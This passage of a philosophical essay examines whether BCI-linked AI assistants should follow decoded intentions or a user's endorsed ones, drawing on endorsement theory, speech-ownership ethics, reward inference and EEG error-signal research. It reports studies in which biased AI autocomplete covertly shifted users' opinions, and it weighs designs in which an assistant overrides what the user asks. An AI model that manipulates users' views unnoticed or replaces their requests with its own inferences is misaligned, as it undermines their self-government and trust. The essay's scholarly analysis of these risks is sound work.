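| Frankfurt's later view | Yes, unless he was resisting the anger | Any sign of resistance at the time |
| Watson | No, if he would disown it when calm | A report from a calm moment, with his reasons |
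| Bratman | No, if his rule was still in force | A standing policy, and some way to know whether he has dropped it |
| Christman and Mele | It depends on how the anger and the rule arose | The history of both, including the assistant's own suggestions |
| Arpaly | His endorsement does not settle whether the act was right | What moves him across many situations, and a judgment of whether those are good reasons |

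The accounts of Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman agree when the man fights his anger as he writes, but disagree when he is glad of it. Anyone who calls version C unendorsed because he would reject the message on reflection therefore sides with Watson, and usually with Bratman, against Frankfurt.

The disagreement affects what an assistant should ask. Asking "Do you want to send this?" only confirms the first-order desire that the device has already decoded. Asking "Are you happy to be acting on your anger?" is closer to what Frankfurt had in mind, but an angry man may say yes. At two in the morning, his answer to either question would not reliably show what he values.

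Of the kinds of evidence in the table, a standing policy is the most practical, because the user can state it in plain words and withdraw it later, and the device does not have to detect it in his brain activity. A policy that someone adopts calmly and can give reasons for will often be good evidence of his values in Watson's sense too, so a developer could use it without choosing between Watson's theory and Bratman's. The fact that policies are practical to use is not evidence for Bratman's theory.

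### The central argument

These accounts bear on an argument for building assistants that respond to more than the decoded intention:

1. An assistant should serve its user's self-government.
2. A user governs himself when he acts on desires he endorses.
3. A decoded intention can differ from an endorsed one.
4. The device can detect the difference at an acceptable cost.
5. When the two differ, the assistant should therefore follow the endorsed intention.

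Whether a device can detect the difference depends on what it can infer from choices and brain signals. The other three premises can be tested here.

Self-government is an attractive aim, because people with paralysis want a BCI largely to regain control over their lives. The obvious alternative is for an assistant to simply do what its user is telling it to do now, as a keyboard does. People with working hands can send angry messages at night without first having to show that they stand by their anger, and it would be unfair to require this of paralysed people.

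This is a good objection to an assistant that checks for endorsement uninvited. It is weaker in version C, because the man had asked for exactly this help, and ignoring his request would also disregard something he wanted. An assistant that always served Huck's considered judgment would have helped return Jim to slavery, so the premise also has a different limit. It is plausible as a default, provided other people's interests can override it and the user has some say in how the assistant applies it.

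The claim that self-government consists in acting on endorsed desires needs further qualification. Frankfurt's willing addict acts on a desire he endorses, but he would have taken the drug anyway. Scanlon, in *Reasons and Passions*, explains that this addict lacks free will because it is only a coincidence that he acts on a desire he wants to act on. An assistant could put its user in the same position. If it sends every message it decodes, and he happens to endorse one, his endorsement had nothing to do with its being sent. He governs himself only if the assistant would not have sent the message had he rejected it. As Beth's case shows, the endorsement also must not come from someone who bypassed his judgment. And for trivial actions like turning on a fan, "endorse" can't mean more than Frankfurt's acceptance by default, or the user would have to reflect on everything he does.

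The safest of the three claims is that a decoded intention can differ from an endorsed one. A decoder's scores do not measure endorsement. Even on Frankfurt's account, which requires the least for endorsement, an unwilling addict does not endorse his desire for drugs, yet a device with a perfect decoder would order them for him.

How often this happens is much less certain and depends partly on which account of endorsement is right. If people endorse whatever they don't resist, such cases will be rare. If they endorse only what they would defend when calm, every heated remark that someone later regrets could count. To measure how often such cases occur, researchers would have to ask users some time afterwards whether they still stood by what they had said.

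## Whether the user owns what an assisted device says

Asking people whether they still stand by what they said is harder when a machine chose some of the words. Bradford Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, has ALS and cannot speak. In 2025 he invited questions on the social network X and used Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to draft his replies. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft", he wrote, according to Tangermann's report for the news site Futurism.

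He mainly gains speed. Scientific American, which seems to describe the same volunteer without naming him, reports that Grok suggests and drafts replies and that he can produce synthetic speech at a normal conversational pace. Casey Harrell managed six words a minute with a head-controlled mouse, a rate at which a 30-word reply would take five minutes. Tangermann repeats a worry from MIT Technology Review that this way of writing blurs who the author is. Nita Farahany, an ethicist at Duke University, suspects that if someone conducts every conversation through a chatbot, it will have an outsized influence on what he says.

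Smith's remark is about responsibility. It leaves open whether the drafts represent him, which is a separate question.

### Speech often has no exact text to match

Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, argue that the obvious test of ownership, whether the device said what the user meant, is often impossible to check. They call a device technically accurate if each stage of processing, from the neural recording to the sound, corresponds to the one before it, and semantically accurate if the output matches what the user wanted to say. Semantic accuracy is hard to check because people in ordinary conversation tend to start with what Maslen and Rainey call a hazy intention. A speaker knows she wants to disagree with someone, or to back up a friend, but she finds the words as she goes, so she has no finished sentence in mind to compare with the output.

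Assisted movement is easier to check against the user's intentions than assisted speech. A person who steers a wheelchair across a room has a clear goal and may not care which path the chair takes. With speech, people usually care a great deal about the wording, because choosing words is a large part of expressing oneself. Maslen and Rainey conclude that automation takes more away from the user in a speech device than in a wheelchair, and that developers should give up some efficiency to let users shape a sentence as it forms.

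Neuralink's latest demonstration falls somewhere between the two. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026), a Chinese news report from October, Kenneth, who has had ALS for seven years, can imagine saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and a Grok agent then carries it out on his computer. In the demonstration it opened YouTube, a goal that one sentence can fully state, as with the wheelchair. If the task were "answer my brother's email", the agent would have to supply nearly everything that mattered in the reply, and Kenneth's instruction would contain little to check it against.

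### Endorsement in place of accuracy

Maslen and Rainey therefore look at how the user relates to the output. Word-for-word accuracy isn't sufficient for ownership, since a device could perfectly transcribe an intrusive thought or a remark that someone was only practising, as in version B of the message to the brother. It isn't necessary either. A device that has learned how a user talks might produce a sentence she is happy to call hers, much as people tell each other "you took the words out of my mouth". Maslen and Rainey even allow that having written and endorsed similar things in the past could be enough for ownership, even if the device predicted most of the present sentence.

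Their own account is this. Suppose the user reflected critically on the content of the output, knowing that the device had influenced it. She owns it if she either

1. would endorse it as coherent with her character, meaning the values, desires and beliefs she holds over time, or
2. could give other reasons for endorsing it, especially if it departs from what she valued or believed before.

The first condition keeps the standard low for routine talk, so a user can own a predicted "good morning, did you sleep well" without thinking about it. The second lets her change her mind. If the man in the story had always defended his brother, "i am tired of you" would not fit his record, but he could own it by explaining that his brother had been taking his money. Maslen and Rainey call the account preliminary. They also distinguish owning a sentence from other people being sure that the user owns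 it, and they would want stricter checks for important decisions.

The account concerns the content of an output, which limits how an assistant could use it. Rainey (2019), in *Neuroprosthetic speech*, had already pointed out that an output can be involuntary and still authentic, for example when it reveals a private thought. In version B, the man might agree that every word he rehearsed reflects how he feels. In version C, he might stand by the words as a description of his feelings and regret only having sent them. He might even happen to endorse the sentence that the decoder made out of noise in version A. An assistant that checked only whether the user would endorse the content could release all three messages.

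### Responsibility and the feeling of having done it

Responsibility depends on what the user controlled and what she could foresee. Suppose she knows that her device occasionally voices a stray thought but leaves it running in a meeting, where it insults a colleague. Maslen and Rainey would say that if she doesn't endorse the insult, she may be to blame for producing it but not for its content. The colleague may find this hard to accept, because listeners tend to assume that even a retracted remark reveals something about the speaker. Maslen and Rainey leave open whether that assumption is fair in ordinary speech.

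The feeling of agency, the sense of doing something oneself, is different again. Maslen and Rainey cite work by Frederic Gilbert and colleagues to support the point that someone can feel estranged from what a device does while being satisfied that it did what he intended. The reverse could happen with a voice device, if the user hears a sentence as her own although the language model supplied half of it.

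Farahany had connected these ideas more closely in a 2011 article that Maslen and Rainey quote at length. She argued that freedom of action requires an intention, an action, and identification with the action, and that praise or blame is misplaced without identification. In her view, identification requires both that the actor be subjectively aligned with the action and that objective onlookers, who may know facts about its causes, be able to see it as the actor's own.

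Maslen and Rainey take "subjective alignment" to mean roughly the feeling of agency, and they reply that someone could knowingly operate a device, feel estranged from the result, and still be responsible for it. That is convincing if they have read Farahany correctly. But she also writes of an actor who fails to "appreciate the action as his own", which might mean that he doesn't endorse it. In that case they disagree less than it seems, since Maslen and Rainey also doubt that a user deserves blame for content she doesn't own. They would still disagree about whether the user can be blamed for producing it at all, and here Maslen and Rainey's view seems better. The man in version C composed the message and chose to send it. If failing to identify with it afterwards were enough to excuse him, people could escape responsibility for most of the things they regret.

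Bradford Smith can take responsibility for his posts by knowing how Grok drafts them and choosing to publish them. By publishing them, he agrees to answer for the words, whoever wrote them.

### Reasons for working the device

A user may also pick words because the device handles them well. Rainey (2023), in *A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices*, imagines someone whose synthetic voice makes an ugly "s", so she settles for "What a powerful little coffee" when she wants to say "That's some seriously strong espresso". In a more extreme case, a user discovers that the device produces "Let us know what you think" most clearly when he silently says "Lettuce no watch youth ink". He has a good reason for thinking those words, but it concerns how the device works.

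Rainey sorts such reasons with a scheme that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio developed for partly automated cars. For example, a driver turns the wheel to overtake, and overtakes to get home. Similarly, the speaker's overall aim is for people to understand her. She chooses a phrase that serves this aim within the device's limits, and silently says what will trigger the device to produce it. She endorses the sentence as the best available means, which is a weaker endorsement than if it were what she would like to have said. Rainey thinks that users therefore have less ownership of what the device says than is desirable, that this follows from their skill in using it, and that listeners should interpret them generously.

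Ordinary speakers do some of this too. People who stammer avoid certain sounds, and anyone speaking a foreign language says what they have the words for. So I would not be surprised if most users regarded "powerful little coffee" as theirs, though it might irritate them.

The more serious consequence is that a developer can't safely infer a user's style from the drafts she accepts. Rainey observes that working with a language model's predictions is often easier than working against them, so a user may have practical reasons to accept a phrase that isn't how she talks. Her acceptance is then evidence that the draft was good enough for the effort it saved. An assistant that learned from accepted drafts would count a phrase such as "powerful little coffee" as her style. It could later cite her own messages as proof that the phrase fits her character, and the first of Maslen and Rainey's conditions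 relies on that evidence.

### Whether the device shapes the endorsement

The more basic difficulty is that the device may change what the user would endorse. Matt Angle of Paradromics asked in Scientific American whether people who hand over some control will feel that the action is disembodied or come to feel that it was what they wanted all along. Farahany expects the second: "What you express, you incorporate into your identity". If Farahany is right, a user could sincerely pass Maslen and Rainey's test because of the influence the test is supposed to examine.

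Experiments on choice blindness suggest that people can be poor judges of where their endorsements come from. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. People missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Hall and Johansson later secretly reversed some of the moral statements that people had rated on a questionnaire, and many then defended the opposite of their original answer. This is a problem for Maslen and Rainey's second condition, because being able to give reasons for a sentence does not show that the reasons came before it. However, none of these people were using a BCI, and users might well notice if a personal message, such as one to a brother, had been reversed.

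The evidence on AI writing assistants is closer to Bradford Smith's situation. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. When the assistant was biased toward one side, people argued for that side twice as often as those who wrote without AI. They also reported holding that opinion significantly more often afterwards.

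In a larger study, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group saw autocomplete suggestions that favoured the tests, a second read the same arguments as a list before writing, and a control group wrote unaided. The autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than the control group on a five-point scale. This shift was larger than the effect of reading the list, and it also appeared among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggested text.

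The second experiment is more useful here because the researchers had recorded the opinions of its 1,097 participants weeks earlier. Participants exposed to the assistant's bias moved from their earlier positions towards the assistant's on topics such as the death penalty and fracking, while the control group did not move. Most of the exposed participants thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

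Maslen and Rainey anticipated some of this, since their test requires the user to know that the device shaped the output. This requirement serves a similar purpose to John Christman's question about whether a person would have resisted the process that gave her a desire. But when Williams-Ceci and colleagues tried something close to it, warning some participants about the bias before they wrote and telling others immediately afterwards, neither reduced the shift. Knowing in general that a device has an influence therefore seems not to be enough. A defender of the account could reply that critical reflection requires more specific information, such as seeing one's answer from three weeks ago beside today's. Dolan's report describes no such comparison, so whether this reply succeeds is still an open question.

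### How suggestions change the work of writing

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how the influence comes about. They replayed writing sessions to 19 people straight afterwards and asked what they had been thinking. They also analysed 1,291 sessions from Jakesch's earlier experiment. Writers were asking themselves "Do I agree with this suggestion?" instead of the usual "What do I think about this?" Many accepted any suggestion that did not contradict their views. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong".

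In the larger dataset, writers took about 31 percent of their text from the assistant and finished only about 7.5 percent sooner, partly because they spent time evaluating suggestions. Their essays followed the topics of the suggestions. People with a critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and those who rejected a suggestion sometimes stayed on its subject to argue against it. Writers still felt in control because they could always edit the text.

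Freudenburg, Berezutskaya and Herbert (2024), in *The ethics of speech ownership in the context of neural control*, mention two practical measures for speech devices: letting users review an output before anyone else receives it, and letting them choose a language model with a particular style, such as formal or informal. Review would let a user catch a sentence she disagrees with, but it would do little about one she agrees with and had not thought of herself. Some of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed accepted suggestions of that kind.

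How far these results apply to BCI users is uncertain. The researchers deliberately biased the assistants, the participants wrote only one short text each, and much of the evidence comes from overlapping research groups and partly from the same data. A person's feelings about his brother may also be firmer than his views on standardised testing. But a BCI user may write with an assistant every day for years, and accepting a draft saves him far more than 7.5 percent of his time, so he is probably at least as inclined to accept one as the study participants were.

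### Finding out what one thinks by speaking

A good reply to all this is that if influence alone ruined ownership, nobody would own much of what they say. Ordinary speakers also find out what they think by speaking, as Maslen and Rainey themselves point out, and other people's words help them do it. A man may realise that he is angry with someone when a friend says, "It sounds as if you're angry with him." One of the writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed said that the issue of misinformation would never have come to mind without the assistant. The assistant may have biased the writer, but the writer could equally have learned of a real consideration and judged it independently.

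A change of opinion is therefore not enough to show that an endorsement is induced. It matters more whether the user would have endorsed the opposite just as readily if the device had suggested it. The friend's remark helps only because the man can reject it, and he would probably have rejected "it sounds as if you've forgiven him". Jakesch's participants, by contrast, shifted towards whichever side their assistant had been randomly assigned. A friend is also clearly another person, whereas Maslen and Rainey worry that a BCI user may mistake the device's suggestion for her own voice.

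### Telling real endorsement from induced endorsement

The simplest check is to ask the user again later whether he endorses the draft. If he accepted it because he was tired, he may disown it the next morning, and a delayed rating would show that. But if the draft changed his mind and the change lasted until morning, the rating would miss it. Nobody yet knows how long such changes last, since Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects.

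Comparing assisted with unassisted output is more informative. Suppose a woman receives 200 invitations over a year. For a random half, the assistant offers draft replies that lean towards polite acceptance. For the other half, she writes alone. The day after each reply, she rates whether she stands by it.

| | Writing alone | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations answered | 100 | 100 |
| Declined | 40 | 20 |
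| Answers she stands by the next day | 95 | 95 |

The comparison shows about 20 more acceptances with drafts than without. She disowned only five of her assisted answers, so the ratings alone suggest no problem, but she now endorses at least 15 acceptances that she would probably not have written by herself.

Her unassisted answers don't necessarily show what she wants either. Declining may take fewer words, and at six words a minute she may have been turning down dinners she wanted to go to. Rainey's point about the coffee applies to any device, with or without a chatbot. To find out which explanation is right, the developer could make the drafts lean towards accepting on some days and towards declining on others. If her answers follow the drafts both ways, her endorsement is weak evidence of what she wants. If she accepts dinners and turns down conferences whichever way the drafts lean,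 it is much stronger evidence. The trial would need her consent, and any days without drafts would be less convenient for her.

An easier method is to ask for the gist first. Before showing any draft, the assistant could have the user choose "yes" or "no", or type two or three words, and then write only drafts that fit. This suits vague intentions fairly well, because a speaker who hasn't chosen her words usually knows whether she wants to agree or refuse. She can also compare the finished message with the gist she gave before seeing any suggestions. The gist would not protect her tone or her choice of topics, which tended to follow the suggestions in the sessions that Bhat and colleagues analysed. To check those, the developer would still need some messages that she had written alone.

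## Inferring endorsed goals from choices and brain signals

Next-day ratings and messages written without drafts can help show whether a user endorses what an assistant writes, but they take time and effort from the user. Developers would rather learn this from the choices and brain responses the device already records. The fourth premise of the central argument is that a device can detect, with an acceptable burden, when a decoded intention differs from an endorsed one. Whether that premise holds depends largely on whether these data are enough.

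### Choices as evidence of what someone values

Economists use the revealed preference approach to infer what people prefer from what they choose. If someone takes tea when she could have had coffee, economists conclude that she prefers tea. Reward inference, also called inverse reinforcement learning, extends the idea to sequences of actions. A program observes what a person does and looks for a reward function under which the behaviour makes sense. A reward function is a rule that assigns a value to each action in each situation.

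People do not choose perfectly, so these programs usually assume some noise:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and with a very large β she almost always chooses the best action.

Suppose the man in the story is furious with his brother on ten nights and sends an angry message on eight of them. With two options, the formula says the odds of sending are exp(β × d), where d is the value of sending minus the value of not sending. His odds were 4 to 1, so β × d is about 1.39. If β is 1, the value he places on sending is 1.39 higher than the value he places on not sending.

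This model makes a strong assumption about mistakes. As long as β is positive, the better option is always more probable, and serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. The man can sometimes do what he would rather not do, but not on most nights. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model might predict her smoking very well and still be wrong about what she values. If β were −1, the man's eight messages would mean that he values *not* sending by 1.39, and this reading would fit the ten nights just as well as the original one.

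### Why behaviour cannot settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They describe a person by two things, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns wants into actions, including good reasoning, habits and biases. An observer sees only the policy π, which is what the person does in each situation. A planner and a reward function together explain the policy if:

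p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner maps R to π. The proof takes one line, because a planner that outputs π whatever R is meets the condition. Observing more behavior would not help identify R, since the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy.

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and a reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that generates them. The man's case shows why choosing the simplest pair does not help. Suppose he writes angry messages to his brother only at night.

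| What he wants | How he turns it into action | What would serve him |
|---|---|---|
| To write at night but not by day | He does what he wants | Sending the message |
| Never to write | He succeeds by day and gives in at night | Holding the message back |
| Always to write | He succeeds at night and loses his nerve by day | Sending it, and helping him to speak up by day |
| Nothing in particular | He follows a fixed routine | Either |

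All four explanations predict the same behaviour. The first and the last are very simple because, given a record of what he does, a programmer could build either in a line or two of code. The third is the second with two signs reversed, one for what he wants and one for when he chooses correctly. Reversing signs takes hardly any code, so "never to write" and "always to write" are about equally simple. The same holds for any planner p and reward function R, since −p and −R together always produce the same behaviour as p and R.

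Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that a realistic account of human wants is more complex than explanations like the first and last. It would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A program that favored simple explanations would therefore tend to reject the realistic one. The result depends on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the right answer is a single symbol. It holds for languages that, like ordinary ones, can briefly express operations such as reversing a sign.

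The man's instruction that he did not want to write in anger at night does not settle what he wants. A policy includes what a person says, so the instruction also needs explaining. On the third explanation, he gave it because he had lost his nerve. The assistant can take him at his word only if it assumes that his calm statements are a better guide to his wants than his angry ones. Gary Watson makes roughly this assumption when he identifies a person's values with what that person would say in a cool moment.

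Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and think no one can derive them from observation alone. They don't conclude that reward inference is hopeless. People often agree when they judge one another's wants and weaknesses, so they must share many of these assumptions. A developer can build some of them in or let the user choose them.

### Modelling the mistakes

One approach is to model a person's mistakes as a specific bias instead of random noise. Evans and colleagues used hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + k·d, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, she prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to her now. But she also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, so she plans to wait and then changes her mind when the 30th day arrives.

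This pattern can reproduce version C. Suppose that sending the message gives the man immediate relief worth 6 points and does damage worth 10 points the next day. The day before, the relief is one day away and counts for 6/2 = 3, while the damage is two days away and counts for 10/3, or about 3.3, so he resolves not to write. When the moment comes, the relief counts for the full 6 and the damage for 10/2 = 5, so he sends the message. Under the noisy-choice model, either the resolution or the message would have to be a random slip. Under this model, both follow from the same values, by which sending the message leaves him 4 points worse off overall.

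Evans and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated person who walks to a place to eat. In one scene, she takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut shop on the way. A person who foresees the temptation would take a longer route that avoids the shop. In another test, she ate at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once. A model without inconsistent discounting inferred that she preferred donuts, while their model gave a 59 percent probability that she preferred the cafe.

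That is only slightly better than even, so the model avoided a confident error but did not really identify what she wanted. When Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain similar scenes, the participants rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it as the most plausible explanation. However, they had already seen two scenes that suggested she preferred the cafe. Their answers show that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, which is useful if people's shared assumptions are right.

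The model can also allow for false beliefs. Someone who walks to a closed noodle shop may want noodles and not know it is closed. Similarly, the man might write to his brother because he wrongly believes his brother ignored his birthday. His message would then be poor evidence of what he would want if he knew the facts.

But the model corrects only the kinds of human error that its designers specified. It treats impatience as a distortion, so if the man can speak honestly to his brother only when he is angry, the model will wrongly classify his honesty as weakness.

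### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with the example of a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. A host who goes by the guest's behaviour would refill the bowl, although the guest may hope someone will take it away. The paper models users of online platforms as having two selves. When a post or video appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave.

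In their model, q is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more, and p is the probability that the impulsive self carries on regardless. An item is worth v on average while the reflective self is interested, and W is what the user gives up by not doing something else. For anyone who visits the platform, the expected results are:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

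net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − p·W/(1 − p)

In each line, the first term covers the items the user wants and the second covers those he views after he has had enough. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1, so each wanted item gains him 1 point and each extra item loses him 1. A user who wants nine items and never continues on impulse views nine and gains 9 points. Another user wants five (q = 0.8) but continues on impulse 80 percent of the time (p = 0.8), which adds four more. He also views nine items on average, but gains only 1 point.

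A platform that records only the length of visits cannot tell these users apart. If it makes its content more tempting, the second user stays longer, which looks like success. Once p exceeds five sixths, however, visiting leaves him worse off on average, so his reflective self gives up the platform. The platform's record would show use rising steadily and then stopping.

An assistant that learns from accepted drafts and sent messages is in a similar position. In the model, the reflective self controls the decision to visit in the first place, so that decision may be better evidence. For the man, the equivalent would be his decision one morning to let the assistant send messages without confirmation, or to withdraw that permission, rather than what he sends at two in the morning.

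Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and it is reasonable when the choice is about eating potato chips. It would have been wrong for Huckleberry Finn, whose impulse to protect Jim was better than his considered plan to turn him in.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

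Field evidence suggests that people's behaviour and stated preferences differ, though less than critics of social media might expect. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the top ten tweets from Twitter's ranking algorithm, which predicted what the user would reply to, share or linger on, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see others like them.

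Overall, people rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than those in the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological list's political tweets. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it.

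On average, engagement was therefore a fair guide to what people said they wanted, but it was a poor guide for heated political content. If the same is true of messages, a developer could find that a user's behaviour matches his stated wishes across thousands of requests for tea, music and the television, and miss the few angry messages where it doesn't. The study looked at what people read rather than what they wrote, so this would need testing.

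Stated preferences were also biased. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's answers, the resulting list contained less anger and partisanship. Almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by political opponents. The list contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. Milli and colleagues note that they had few tweets to choose from and that the algorithm had selected about half of them. Participants also answered right after reading, so their ratings are closer to immediate judgements than to endorsements on reflection.

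### A cursor steered without the user's knowledge

Unlike Twitter, a neural interface assistant can use brain signals as evidence of what a person wants. In *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity* (Zander, Krol and colleagues, 2016), a computer used people's brain responses to work out where they wanted a cursor to go, although they did not know they were influencing the cursor.

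The cursor jumped between neighbouring points on a grid that had a target in one corner. After each jump, participants pressed one of two keys to indicate whether the move was acceptable for reaching the target. The computer recorded these answers but used EEG instead of them to steer. The EEG response about 180 milliseconds after each jump varied with how far the cursor had strayed from the direction of the target. This signal came mainly from the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead.

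Zander and colleagues first moved a cursor at random 600 times and trained a classifier of brain responses for each person. They labelled moves straight towards the target as correct and moves at least 135 degrees off that direction as incorrect. In the live test with 16 people, the computer classified the brain response to each move and made that direction more or less likely in later moves.

| | Random cursor | Guided by brain responses | Simulated perfect feedback |
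|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to target, 4 × 4 grid | 27 | 13 | 10 |
| Moves to target, 6 × 6 grid | 90 | 23 | 14 |

Feedback from the brain responses closed more than 80 percent of the gap between random and perfect feedback on both grids, even though the classifier was trained only on the smaller one. This is strong evidence that a device can detect people's judgments of a machine's actions without asking them. Zander and colleagues warn that detecting judgments this way also endangers informed consent, and that such a system could pursue aims contrary to the user's.

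But the experiment did not test whether the computer could discover a goal that nobody had specified. The researchers displayed the target and told participants to judge the moves by it, and the classifier's labels came from each move's angle to that target. If a participant had privately preferred a less direct route, some of the moves she liked would have been labeled as errors.

### Robots that learn from error signals

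Recent work uses similar signals to train robots. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles. A decoder estimated the probability of an error-related potential, the brain's response to a perceived mistake. The arm received a reward of 1 minus that probability, combined with rewards and penalties for events such as reaching the goal or hitting an obstacle.

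The decoder was typically 70 to 90 percent accurate across 12 people. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39 percent of attempts. It succeeded in 54 percent when Kim gave it a detailed hand-made reward, and in none when it learned only from successes and collisions. Results varied widely between runs, but they suggest that even an unreliable decoder can help a robot learn, because the errors partly average out over thousands of steps. Errors can't average out this way when an assistant has only one chance to get a message right.

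Kim replayed recordings of people who had watched a different robot, so nobody was watching the arm itself. A recording counted as an error if the robot they had watched had made one. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can learn from noisy signals about errors, but not that it can learn an individual's private wishes.

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports that error-related potentials sped up learning for a robot arm with seven joints, and that the success rate depended on how much weight the feedback received. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) describes learning from changes in blood oxygen in the brain rather than error-related potentials.

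*Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examines how well error signals can be decoded when people receive feedback through more than one sense, some of it conflicting. Twelve people watched a figure move through a maze and pressed a button whenever it went against an arrow. In some conditions, a tone or vibration also indicated whether the move was right. The best decoder's accuracy ranged from about 82 to 91 percent. When the tones contradicted the arrow, accuracy fell from 88 to 82 percent, so a user's surroundings could affect how well an assistant detects errors.

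These results may overstate how accurate the decoder would be in a device that has to work without a button. Liu and colleagues used the EEG from around the button press for error trials and from when the figure reached the junction for other trials, so the decoder could have gained some of its accuracy by detecting the press itself.

Even 85 percent accuracy would lead to many false warnings. Suppose a user sends 100 messages a day and would disown 5 of them. A detector that classifies 85 percent of each kind correctly would flag about 4 of the 5, along with about 14 that the user endorses. Fewer than one in four warnings would be justified. This also assumes that the signal can be used to detect unendorsed messages as accurately as a wrong turn in a maze.

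### The sign of a brain response

Assumptions about value can easily enter this kind of work. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from 20 people in a driving simulator while the car in front braked without warning. They trained a network to predict from images of the road whether a scene would provoke a strong brain response, so nobody had to wear electrodes after that. They then used the prediction as a penalty in training a self-driving program, and so assumed that a strong response marks a scene to avoid. The program got better at avoiding collisions.

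This brain response follows unexpected events in general, and researchers have found it even for surprises unrelated to the task. Treating it as bad makes sense when a car brakes unexpectedly, but would make less sense when someone receives a surprise apology from their brother. Zhuang and colleagues used EEG to measure the strength of the response. Their choice to give it a minus sign was, in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a normative assumption.

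### Whether brain signals break the tie

There is a good case that brain data can reveal more about people's goals than behaviour can. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to behaviour, and two people who behave identically may have reasoned differently. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is playing very confidently. She matches his bet instead of folding. She might want the money and have calculated from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she might be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. Nobody could tell which from this one decision, but anyone who could inspect her reasoning might see whether she was estimating the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner.

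The man's reasoning could differ in the same way. If he wants to write and chooses well, he might be calm as he sends the message. If he wants not to write but gives in, he might show signs of conflict or craving, then an error-related potential when the message is sent. The signal that Synchron detected before wrong selections would be another clue. An assistant that combined these signals would have more evidence of what he wants than one that had only the message.

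Armstrong and Mindermann add that inspecting Alice's reasoning works only if the observer knows what its parts mean. A programmer might name a variable "win probability", but neurons have no such labels. Researchers can call a pattern "conflict" only because they found it in people who reported conflict, or during tasks that they had good reason to think would cause it. To call a pattern "unendorsed", they would again need the user's own reports, and would have to choose whether to ask at night or in the morning, a choice that the user's behaviour did not settle.

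As with Frankfurt's addicts, detecting conflict would not show whether the man endorses sending the message. He would feel torn whether he was giving in to his anger or finally overcoming his fear. An error-related potential after sending would be just as ambiguous, because he might regret the message, have noticed a spelling mistake, or be alarmed at having told the truth.

Defenders of brain data can reply that a measurement can be useful even if it depends on reports. Pain researchers also start from what people say, and a good measure can then help with patients who cannot speak. Zander and colleagues' classifier learned from only two extreme kinds of move, but its output also varied with the directions in between. An assistant might similarly learn from 200 messages that the man had rated the morning after, then estimate how he would rate the next 2,000. Detecting unendorsed messages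 would then take much less work, provided his brain activity that night contained some information about his later judgment.

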